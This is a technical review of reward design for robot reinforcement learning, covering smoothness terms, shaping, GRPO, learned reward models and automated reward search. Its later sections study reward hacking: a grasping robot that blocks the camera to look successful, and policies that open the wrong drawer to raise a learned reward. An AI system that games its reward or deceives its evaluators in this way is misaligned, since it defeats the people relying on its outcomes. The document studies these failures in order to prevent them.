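A positive reward for smoothness has the same weakness. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) rewards each joint in proportion to exp(−|a_t − a_{t−1}|/σ). An unchanging action earns the maximum at every step, so other reward terms have to encourage movement. As with self-certainty, the robot could also increase its total smoothness reward by taking longer.

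In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot received its main reward for reaching a target at the end of the episode and was penalized for motion throughout. Walking was penalized more than standing, so the policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run. The designers countered this with a reward for moving towards the target.

These measures can also miss slow movements. In *Athena-WBC*, increasing the weight of the smoothness terms in the loss didn't remove a slow sway from some of the humanoid's motions. For swings of equal width, jerk grows with the cube of frequency, so a sway at 0.5 cycles per second has 1/8,000 of the jerk of a tremor at 10 cycles per second.

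A smoothness measure that covers only the gripper misses a shaking elbow. *RLMM-Flow* (2026) avoids this by averaging its smoothness term over points on the whole robot.

### A velocity reward that permits drift

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes a subtler fault in a reward for standing still. Bora trained a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall, to walk at a commanded velocity. For a command of zero, the reward at drift speed v was

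exp(−v²/σ²), with σ = 0.5 m/s

An exponential reward for tracking the commanded velocity is a common choice because it is smooth and bounded. But at an unwanted drift of 0.2 m/s it still gives exp(−0.16) = 0.85, and the policy crept forward whenever it was commanded to stand still.

Near zero, the lost reward is approximately v²/σ². Because this is second order in v, a drift ten times slower loses only a hundredth as much. Suppose that stepping slightly forward makes balancing easier and so earns 0.5v elsewhere in the reward. The benefit is an invented number, but the other columns follow from Bora's formulas:

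| Drift (m/s) | Reward lost | Benefit of drifting | Added linear cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 0.20 | 0.148 | 0.100 | 0.300 |

Without the linear penalty, drifting earns more reward than standing still at the three lower speeds, and the reward peaks at about 0.06 m/s. A smaller benefit would reduce the drift but not remove it. The original reward has zero slope at v = 0, so adding any benefit proportional to speed makes a slow enough drift score higher than standing still.

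Bora's remedy was the linear penalty in the last column, 1.5|v|, which applies only when the command is zero. Its slope is the same at any speed, so standing still earns more reward than drifting slowly whenever the benefit of drifting is below 1.5 per m/s. Measured drift fell to 0.01–0.04 m/s, though Bora gives no measured speed from before the change.

Penalties on squared torques and squared action changes also shrink quadratically near zero, so they do little to discourage small tremors. The kernel for the lunar robot avoids this problem by using the absolute change in action.

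### A waist stuck at its limit

In another experiment, on rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist, leaving that joint out of the reward entirely. The change followed a configuration designed for a robot that turns with its hips. After training, the waist stayed at its 45-degree limit at every time step.

If the reward has no term for the waist angle, even a slight advantage to turning further drives the joint to its stop. A penalty on the squared deviation from upright can prevent this, because its slope grows with the angle until it outweighs the advantage. Bora instead gave the waist a target angle, which was zero half the time, and rewarded the policy for matching it.

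Someone had to look at the joint angle to find the twisted waist, because it didn't show in the logged statistics. The policy with the twist had an average reward of 27.4 and fell in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 25.7 and 5.3% for the corrected policy. The rewards aren't strictly comparable, since the two policies trained on different terms, but the lower fall rate suggests that the twist may have helped the robot balance. A smoothness term would not have penalized the twist, because a joint held still against its limit has no jerk.

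Bora used one simulated robot and one training seed, so how often these faults occur elsewhere is unknown. The argument about slopes is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on that robot.

### Comparing all rollouts or only successes

A comparison of smoothness depends on which rollouts are averaged. Suppose two policies have a jerk of 20 in every success and 5 in every failure, because failing means stalling near the drawer. If one succeeds 40% of the time and the other 90%, their averages over all rollouts are 11 and 18.5. The better policy looks much rougher, although both open the drawer equally smoothly when they succeed. If failures are violent collisions instead, the better policy looks smoother.

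Averaging only over successes removes this effect but introduces another. Yu and colleagues calculated success over all 150 layouts but jerk only over successful rollouts. The imitation policy's average jerk of 10.0 comes from the 56 layouts it could solve, while ZPRL's 19.7 comes from 148. If the additional layouts needed more corrections, part of the difference reflects harder starting positions rather than rougher control. Successes-only averages also leave out the most damaging motion, such as the attempts in a real egg-flipping task where the imitation policy moved so fast that the egg flew out of the pan.

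Li, Shi and colleagues don't say which rollouts their jerk figures cover. Ordinary GRPO raised the success rate only from 82.1% to 84.5%, so a change in the mix of successful and failed rollouts probably explains little of the increase in jerk from 0.374 to 0.402.

*The dissociable effects of reward on sequential motor behavior*, a study of human movement, excluded 1,820 trials (8.7%) from its smoothness analysis because people had gone back to hit a missed target, which raised jerk disproportionately. For a robot, the same exclusion would hide the ability to recover from mistakes, which is one of the main reasons to use reinforcement learning.

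A fairer comparison uses only starting positions from which both policies succeed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues do this for one clip of backward running that all their policies completed. The action rate was 1.77 with penalties in the reward, 4.57 without them and 1.32 with the second-difference term in the loss. This comparison still favours easy cases, so a designer should also report the success rate over all rollouts and check failed rollouts separately for high speeds and forces.

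Average episode length can also be a misleading measure of completion time, because it can fall when the robot works faster or when it fails sooner. A failed attempt may run until the time limit or end as soon as the robot drops something. For this reason, Yu and colleagues do not treat their own episode lengths as a measure of efficiency.

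## Combining the signals into one reward

A success flag doesn't distinguish a gentle success from a violent one, and a smoothness term favours a robot that never moves. Designers therefore combine several signals, but a careless combination can create an incentive that none of them creates alone. The main choices are whether to reward the level of a score or its change, whether to add or multiply the terms, and whether to set the weights by hand or search for them.

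### Paying for a level or for a change

Suppose a network scores how far a drawer has opened, from 0 to 1, and the rollout ends once the drawer is fully open. One policy raises the score evenly to 1 in 40 steps. Another opens the drawer to 0.9 and holds it there for 100 steps. If the reward at each step is the current score, the first policy's total is 0.025 + 0.05 + … + 1 = 20.5, and the second policy gets 90 from the hold alone. Training would teach the robot to stop just short of finishing, unless there were a completion bonus of at least 70.

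If the reward at each step is instead the change in the score, the intermediate values cancel and the total is the final score minus the initial one. The policy that finishes gets 1.0 and the one that hovers gets 0.9. Giving the score only at the end of the rollout, as Luo and colleagues did in their drawer experiments, also removes the problem.

The changes cancel only if each one is the difference between two levels. Some reward models instead judge each change directly from two images, and Zhang and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate over a series of these judgements. If a model gave +0.10 for opening the drawer a little and −0.08 for closing it again, the robot would gain 0.02 each time it repeated the cycle.

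A designer may be tempted to pay only for positive changes, so that a slip costs nothing. The robot can then earn more by undoing its work and repeating it. A running maximum prevents this by paying only when the score exceeds its previous best. The totals for four constructed rollouts, each starting with a closed drawer, are:

| Rollout | All changes | Positive changes only | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
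| Opens the drawer fully | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Opens it to 0.9 and holds it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Opens it to 0.5 and closes it, ten times | 0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Opens it to 0.9, then closes it | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the 1990s, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles (recounted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

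Rewarding only positive changes also rewards noise. If the network's readings scatter independently around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, an untouched drawer produces an average reward of 0.028 per step. Over 100 steps this totals 2.8, nearly three times the reward for opening the drawer. With a running maximum, the same noise would add only about 0.13.

The running maximum has its own weaknesses. As the last row shows, a robot keeps its reward after undoing its work. A single reading that is too high can also block the reward for later progress. In VLLR, Yong and colleagues give the example of progress readings of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The robot receives 0.8 for the false peak and then nothing until its score passes 0.9. Such peaks often occur when the vision-language model mistakes something else for the target object.

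VLLR addresses this with a median filter, which compares each reading with the median of its neighbours, for example the two before and the two after. For the false peak, the median of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 is 0.15. The reading exceeds this by more than a set threshold, so the filter replaces it with zero, and the five rewards become 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0. The filter needs later readings, so it runs after the rollout. With this window, an error that lasts four readings gets through. Yong and colleagues use the progress reward only to prepare PPO's baseline network, during 200,000 of 50 million training steps, which limits the harm from any remaining errors.

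### Potential-based shaping

Paying for changes comes close to a method with a mathematical guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that a designer can add a reward of the following form without changing which policy is optimal:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, such as a progress score.

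Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for rollouts that end. Let U be the discounted total of the original rewards in a rollout of N steps. The shaping rewards, discounted in the same way, add

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1})]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

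γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the new total is U − Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

The potential must be zero wherever a rollout stops, including at a time limit. In a counterexample from Grześ, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. For any γ above 10/99, the shaped reward is higher for the second ending.

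A robot that holds the drawer at 0.9 until time runs out must therefore lose its 0.9 of progress reward on the last step. A robot that opens the drawer fully must also lose its 1.0, so only the original success reward distinguishes the two. The guarantee doesn't cover the totals of 0.9 and 1.0 in the earlier example because they come from a progress reward without this final correction. With the correction but no success reward, every rollout would receive the same total and the robot would have nothing to learn.

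The discount factor in F must match the one used in training. If training uses γ = 0.99 but the designer rewards the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s), opening the drawer by 0.5 and closing it on the next step gives a discounted total of 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.005. The robot could collect this reward repeatedly. The standard proof also assumes that Φ is fixed and depends only on the state, although Grześ notes that a potential can change during training under fairly mild conditions. A running maximum depends on the past, so it can serve as Φ only if the state includes the best score so far.

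Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows how to convert other bonuses, such as rewards for exploring, into potential-based form. In two small grid worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy.

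Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but real training may never reach that policy. A misleading potential can still slow learning or steer it towards a poor policy. If the original reward is a proxy, shaping also preserves its faults.

### Why shaping can cancel under GRPO

Under PPO, adding the shaping term F to the reward gives exactly the same advantages as leaving the reward unchanged and adding Φ to the baseline network's predictions. Shaping therefore helps mainly while those predictions are still poor. Preparing the baseline network with progress estimates, as Yong and colleagues do, should provide much of the same benefit.

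GRPO has no such network. It compares the totals of whole rollouts, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that its baseline estimates only the value of the starting state. All the rollouts in a group start from the same scene. If the final potential is zero and GRPO sums rewards without discounting (γ = 1), shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every total and from their mean, so the advantages don't change. Eight failures that had zero advantage before shaping still have zero advantage afterwards, however close some of them came to the handle.

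If a designer uses GRPO this way and sets the final potential to zero, shaping does no harm but doesn't help. If the final state instead keeps its real progress score, the total reward can rank failed attempts, but a policy can then raise that score without succeeding.

The cancellation happens because GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same credit. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) illustrates crediting each step separately with an output of two tokens, which could equally be two robot actions. The potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so the changes sum to zero, but a method that credits each step separately would still reinforce the first action and discourage the second. However, a nonzero update doesn't necessarily improve the true outcome.

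*PGPO* (2026) assigns credit step by step for agents that act over several turns. It estimates potentials from statistics within the group and turns their one-step differences into advantages. The progress advantage of Qing and colleagues similarly credits each action chunk with the reduction in distance to the goal. These methods retain a signal that GRPO would cancel, but the proof above covers added rewards and may not apply to advantages built this way.

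### Adding terms or gating them

A smoothness term is meant to change which policy is best, so potential-based shaping isn't suitable for it. The designer wants the term to favor smoother movements among those that succeed, without encouraging the robot to stand still.

Suppose success pays 1 and smoothness has a weight of 0.5. A motionless robot has a smoothness of 1.0 and a moving one 0.6. If the robot succeeds in 15% of its attempts, trying earns 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45 on average, while standing still earns 0.5. The designer can reverse this order by multiplying smoothness by success, which makes success a gate for the smoothness reward:

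R = success + 0.5 · success · smoothness

| Success rate when trying | Added: trying | Added: still | Gated: trying | Gated: still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 |

If the terms are summed, trying the task earns more reward on average than not trying only when the robot succeeds more than 20% of the time, whereas with the gate it does so at any success rate above zero. SmoothVLA's reward is also gated, since it multiplies success by a factor that decreases as jerk increases.

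A gate withholds all reward from failed attempts, so it doesn't help a weak policy learn. It also depends on an accurate success signal. If a learned classifier mistakes a shut drawer for an open one, a motionless robot receives both the success reward and the maximum smoothness reward.

Designers can also gate the rewards for intermediate steps. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso. The revision multiplied the reward for forward movement by the smaller of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with one hand earned nothing for forward movement. Using the average score would have given half the reward. The revision also made the reward for hand contact depend on both hands touching the package.

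### Ranking rollouts with the same outcome

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, try to get a signal from failures without letting any of them outrank a success. Their reward is

R = success + λq, with λ = 0.2

where q is a quality score between 0 and 1. Failures score between 0 and 0.2, and successes between 1 and 1.2. Quality can therefore change the order only among rollouts with the same outcome. In the main experiments, q depends on the hardest contact with any object other than the target. A rollout without such contact scores 1, and the score falls to 0 at a limit chosen from 256 rollouts of the initial policy.

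Deng and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other seven rollouts in a group of eight from each rollout's reward. They skip GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation because it would undo the small weight on quality. If all eight rollouts fail, and one has a quality of 0.6 while the others have 0.5, its advantage is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.02, compared with roughly 1 for a lone success.

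Prism-GRPO was tested on four simulated tasks from RoboTwin, two of which require both arms, with five training runs each. It needed 22 to 56% fewer rollouts to match the best average success rate of GRPO with a success flag. The largest reduction was on lifting a pot, where ordinary GRPO had to discard 70% of its earliest rollouts because every attempt in their groups had the same outcome. The benefit shrank with larger groups and nearly vanished at 32 rollouts per group, since larger groups more often contain both successes and failures.

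Part of the gain may come from breaking ties. When Deng and colleagues replaced q with random numbers, the can-moving task still needed 24% fewer rollouts, versus 41% fewer with the real scores. In the pot task, though, training with random numbers never reached the target. The quality term also matters in groups with mixed outcomes. Using it in every group nearly doubled the success rate compared with using it only in groups where all outcomes were the same.

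Prism-GRPO also reduced one form of reward gaming. In the can-moving task, the robot should lift a can and place it beside a pot, but some policies pushed the pot towards the can instead, and the simulator counted this as a success. Across training runs, the rate of this behaviour was 0.7 to 7.0% with the success flag alone and 0.6 to 1.3% with Prism-GRPO. It reached 20% with RL-ZVP, which uses the policy's entropy to extract a signal from groups in which every attempt had the same outcome. On a physical robot, with 25 trials per policy, the RL-ZVP policy pushed the pot five times and the Prism-GRPO policy never did. The Prism-GRPO policy completed the task properly six times and the policy trained on the success flag alone did so four times, a difference too small to show that either was better.

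Ranking every success above every failure doesn't fully remove the incentive to stand still. With a weight of 0.2 in the smoothness example, attempting the task earns more reward on average than standing still only if the success rate exceeds 8%. The contact score creates the same incentive, because a robot that never moves doesn't hit anything.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge their theory assumes that improving quality doesn't work against success. To check whether the two are correlated, they ran trained policies 56 times in each of 256 scenes per task. In scenes that produced both successes and failures, the successes had higher average quality, by 0.45 to 0.87 depending on the task. Comparing rollouts within a scene rules out scene difficulty as a confounder. But these policies were the most successful from training, and a weak policy may fail differently. The method is most plausible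 for tasks where failures are clumsy, and riskier for tasks where the robot usually fails by stalling.

### Setting the weights or searching for them

Prism-GRPO has only one weight, λ, and its results varied little between λ = 0.2 and 0.9 on the two tasks tested. Rewards with many terms are harder to tune. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which 92% of practitioners tuned their rewards by hand and 89% reported that the result was suboptimal.

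In a simulator, a language model can automate this work by writing the reward as code. A system called Eureka generates several reward programs, trains a policy with each, and has the language model revise the best program using statistics such as the average of each reward term. But these statistics may be similar whether the robot pushed a package or threw it.

The Reward Design Agent (RDA) of Lee and colleagues adds video to this loop. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of subtask terms. After training, GPT-5 evaluates recordings of each policy, scoring it from 0 to 1 on every subtask and describing what went wrong. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises the subtasks and the code. The process runs for five rounds.

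Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. The simulator determined success. GPT-4.1 rated how well the videos aligned with the instruction on a five-point scale, and Lee and colleagues rescaled the ratings to 0–1.

| Source of the reward code | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
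|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

RDA and Eureka succeeded about equally often, but on the humanoid tasks RDA's policies followed the instruction much more closely. Eureka's policy delivered the package by throwing it, although the instruction was to maintain contact and push. RDA's policy reached 100% success on this task early in the search, but its alignment was only 0.30 because the robot was leaning on the package. Further revisions raised alignment to 0.68, although the success rate could not rise any further. A designer who stopped the search when success reached 100% would have kept the policy that leaned on the package.

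The video analysis accounts for most of the gain. In a test on two tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka that reused earlier checkpoints raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. However, the search takes a lot of compute. Each ManiSkill task uses five rounds of four candidates, which means training 20 policies for 50 million simulator steps each, or a billion steps in total. Reducing the candidates from eight per round to one lowered success on the two test tasks from 1.0 to 0.20.

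The alignment scores warrant some caution because one OpenAI model guided the search and another scored the result, and both may miss the same faults. ROOT, which keeps a tree of past reward programs so that the search can return to an earlier one, was also evaluated by people. A video model gave it an average alignment score of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the baselines. Human evaluators also favoured ROOT, but only modestly, preferring its behaviour in 51 to 63% of pairwise comparisons.

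Searching for better reward code also doesn't resolve conflicts between terms. In RDA's basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it at the basket. Lee and colleagues suggest telling the policy which subtask it is on. Other designs add more terms. Robometer's recipe, for example, combines a step cost, a progress reward and early termination. The designer then has to check how each addition interacts with the others.

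## How training exploits a flawed reward

In an early example of reward hacking, a simulated robot was supposed to learn grasping from people's choices between pairs of video clips. Instead, it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the developers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

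In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured how such damage grows with optimisation. They built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agent's capability, for instance by changing the size of its network or the length of its training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so the drop may not be predictable from weaker agents' results.

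*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for the effect in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and smaller models trained on its preferences served as proxies. As reinforcement learning raised the proxy score, the true score first rose and then fell, along the curve

true score = d · (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the policy has lost everything it gained. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher true scores.

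Larger policies did not over-optimise more than smaller ones in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the results of Pan and colleagues. The results may differ because the language-model experiments compared policies at equal distances from their starting points, whereas a more capable agent may move further in the same amount of training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that earlier research hasn't established how far a policy can move for a given amount of preference data.

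In all this work, a falling true score is the sign of trouble, but Luo and colleagues found damage that can occur while that score is still rising.

### Training on a reward that confuses two drawers

The drawer task requires opening the middle drawer 54 mm, and the upper drawer starts partly open. A wrong-object failure is a rollout that opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further without opening the middle drawer the required distance. The simulator's record of drawer positions, which the reward models never receive, determines the category. The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and committed a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

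Luo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of this policy with PPO, changing only the reward and the random seed. Robometer's reward was its success probability at the last of eight frames. RoboReward's was its expected score on the five-point rubric, rescaled to 0–1. As a control, other copies received the simulator's measure of completion, which is the middle drawer's final opening as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1. The changes after training, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

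| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's own recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Simulator's completion measure | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

All three learned rewards made the policy better at its task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. After training on Robometer, the policy succeeded in 27.4% of rollouts and failed by opening the wrong drawer in 25.0%. Training on the completion measure raised success at least as much, but the interval for the change in wrong-object failures includes zero.

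Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five completion runs. Five runs per reward is a small sample, but the two ranges don't overlap. If the reward made no difference, the probability of so complete a separation would be 0.8% (2 of the 252 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five). Three more runs with each reward, on a second machine, showed the same separation.

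The success rate also understates the problem, because a rollout that opens both drawers counts as a success. Across all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, and about half the gain came from rollouts that also pulled the upper drawer open. With the completion measure, such rollouts made up about a quarter of the gain.

The Robometer and completion policies had moved about the same distance from the initial policy, with KL divergences of 2.46 and 2.33 nats per decision, so the difference in their results wasn't simply due to how far they had moved. That difference was similar at every threshold tested from 5 to 50 mm, not just at 20 mm.

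Robometer's own recipe subtracts one point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the rollout once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. It therefore favours rollouts that look successful early. In a related set of drawer rollouts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this success threshold, compared with 73% of real successes. The failures also passed it earlier on average, which reduced their total step penalty.

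A second study used a different cabinet layout and started from a policy already trained on both reward models. Robometer training raised wrong-object failures by 3.8 ± 3.0 points, while training on completion changed them by −1.6 ± 2.9. Luo and colleagues made 2,560 comparisons of the same test scenes before and after Robometer training. Failures that had not involved the wrong object became successes in 302 comparisons and wrong-object failures in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training therefore mostly turned other kinds of failure into either successes or wrong-object failures.

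### The same reward in different arrangements

The stacking task asked the robot to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside it. Half of the demonstrations had stacked the target and half the decoy, and the initial policy chose between the cubes mainly by position. Robometer's average score also depended on the position:

| Cube stacked | From the first position | From the second position |
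|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

With the target in the first position and the decoy in the second, stacking the decoy earned a higher reward than stacking the target (0.67 against 0.55). Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in three runs trained on Robometer's reward, and fell to zero in three runs rewarded for true success. The change in the wrong-object rate differed between the two groups by 68.8 percentage points (95% interval 61.0 to 76.9).

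When the cubes swapped places, stacking the target received a higher reward than stacking the decoy (0.73 against 0.52), and Robometer training eliminated wrong-object stacks. Training also eliminated them when the target stayed in the first position but the decoy was sometimes blue. Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy only 0.17 from the second position, so choosing the target's position had a higher average reward across both decoy colours. Success rose to 84% or more in both arrangements.

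Luo and colleagues predicted the direction of all three results before training. The reward model was the same each time, so whether the robot learned the right task depended on the cubes' positions and the decoy's colour.

### Trials on a physical robot

The drawer policies also ran on a Franka Research 3 arm with a cabinet matching the simulated one, without any further training. Each row below covers 120 trials, and the two trained conditions pool three training runs each:

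| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained conditions differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The success rates are less certain. Robometer training raised success by 6.7 ± 9.2 points over the initial policy, which is consistent with no improvement.

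All of this evidence comes from a single preprint, with two simulated tasks and one to eight training runs per reward. The hardware trials cover only the drawer task, and none of the policies is a VLA. The set-up also made this failure likely to grow during training, because the upper drawer started partly open and the initial policy already made the mistake in about one attempt in seven. A policy that almost never opens the wrong drawer would have less of this behaviour to reinforce.

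### Why success and failure can grow together

The closed form for the KL penalty, which reweights each initial rollout by exp(r/β) for its reward r, explains the joint rise. If an outcome c has an initial share p0(c), its new share is

p_β(c) = p0(c) · M_c / M

where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial rollouts with that outcome, and M is the average over all initial rollouts. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the ratio becomes

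M_c / M ≈ 1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all rollouts) / β

This is why, under such weak optimisation, only outcomes with above-average rewards grow.

For the initial drawer policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining 68.7% of rollouts. Treating the score as constant within each outcome, the calculation for β = 1 is:

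| Outcome | Initial share | exp(score) | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.172 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.141 | 1.84 | 0.259 | 18% |
| Other failure | 0.687 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58% |

Robometer scores successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures, and it scores most other rollouts far lower. Training therefore makes both successes and wrong-object failures more common. A reward can reinforce a failure even when it ranks success highest.

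Real scores vary within each outcome, so Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to the 512 individual rollouts. They chose β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the eight training runs averaged increases of 10.0 and 10.2. The formula may have underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures because the trained policies made movements that the initial policy never produced.

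The overall mean is the right comparison for the drawers because a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout. In stacking, the robot chooses between two cubes, so the alternative to stacking the decoy is stacking the target. With the target in the second position, decoy stacks scored 0.52, well above the overall mean of 0.34, but training still eliminated them because target stacks scored 0.73. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing which of the policy's behaviours can replace each other.

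### When success starts to fall

As β gets smaller, an outcome's best-scoring rollouts matter more relative to its mean. The following constructed example uses the drawer policy's shares and means. In one version, every wrong-object failure scores 0.61. In the other, half score 0.42 and half score 0.80, so the mean is still 0.61.

| β | Success, equal scores | Wrong object, equal scores | Success, varied scores | Wrong object, varied scores |
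|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 31% | 39% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 32% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 31% | 9% | 91% |

With varied scores, success rises and then collapses, as the true score did in the language-model experiments. The two versions look almost the same under weak optimisation (β = 1), so results at that level don't predict the collapse.

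Robometer's scores had the pattern that leads to such a collapse. In the second drawer study, Luo and colleagues scored 20,992 rollouts from the initial policy and various stages of training. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, 13 were wrong-object failures. Training in that study ended while success was still rising.

Success did fall in a simpler protocol, where they froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to turn into actions. Two GRPO runs on Robometer gave these results, each out of 64 rollouts:

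| | Success, run 1 | Wrong object, run 1 | Success, run 2 | Wrong object, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial selector | 12 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Trained on Robometer | 4 | 54 | 4 | 53 |
| Trained on completion | 54 | 1 | 58 | 0 |

The completion results show that the 24 sequences included good ones, but the selector trained on Robometer settled on others that scored higher.

The selectors ended only about 2 nats of KL divergence from their starting point, whereas the fully fine-tuned drawer policies moved 2.46 nats at each of 75 decisions, or about 185 nats per rollout. But the two selectors raised Robometer's score by 0.42 and 0.49, compared with 0.14 for full fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly concludes that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, and that the methods look more alike when compared by the rise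 in the proxy score. A policy with a small KL divergence may therefore no longer be in the range where success rises.

Success can also fall sharply even when the proxy reward rises only slightly. In one stacking run, the reward was a similarity score from LIV, a model that compares images with text. Training raised the score only from −0.170 to −0.163, but successes fell from 20 to 6 out of 64. A selector trained on true success reached 63 successes, while its LIV score fell.

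Wrong-object failures clearly rose in 11 of the 29 cases in the selector experiments. Each case was one training run or, for stacking, one training run with one decoy colour. The 11 cases included all five drawer runs on Robometer and none of the six on LIV.

### What counts as reward hacking

Formal definitions disagree about whether the drawer policies hacked their reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

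J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average total reward. In other words, it must be possible to raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

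The second proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy reward and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a proxy reward of 0.9 but a true reward of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if all randomised policies are allowed, any proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

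Almost any practical proxy is hackable by this standard. Robometer is hackable before any training, because a policy that always opened the upper drawer would raise the average score from 0.32 to about 0.61 while lowering success to zero. The definition can't be used to predict whether a particular training run will go wrong, only what could. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative, and leave open the question of when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

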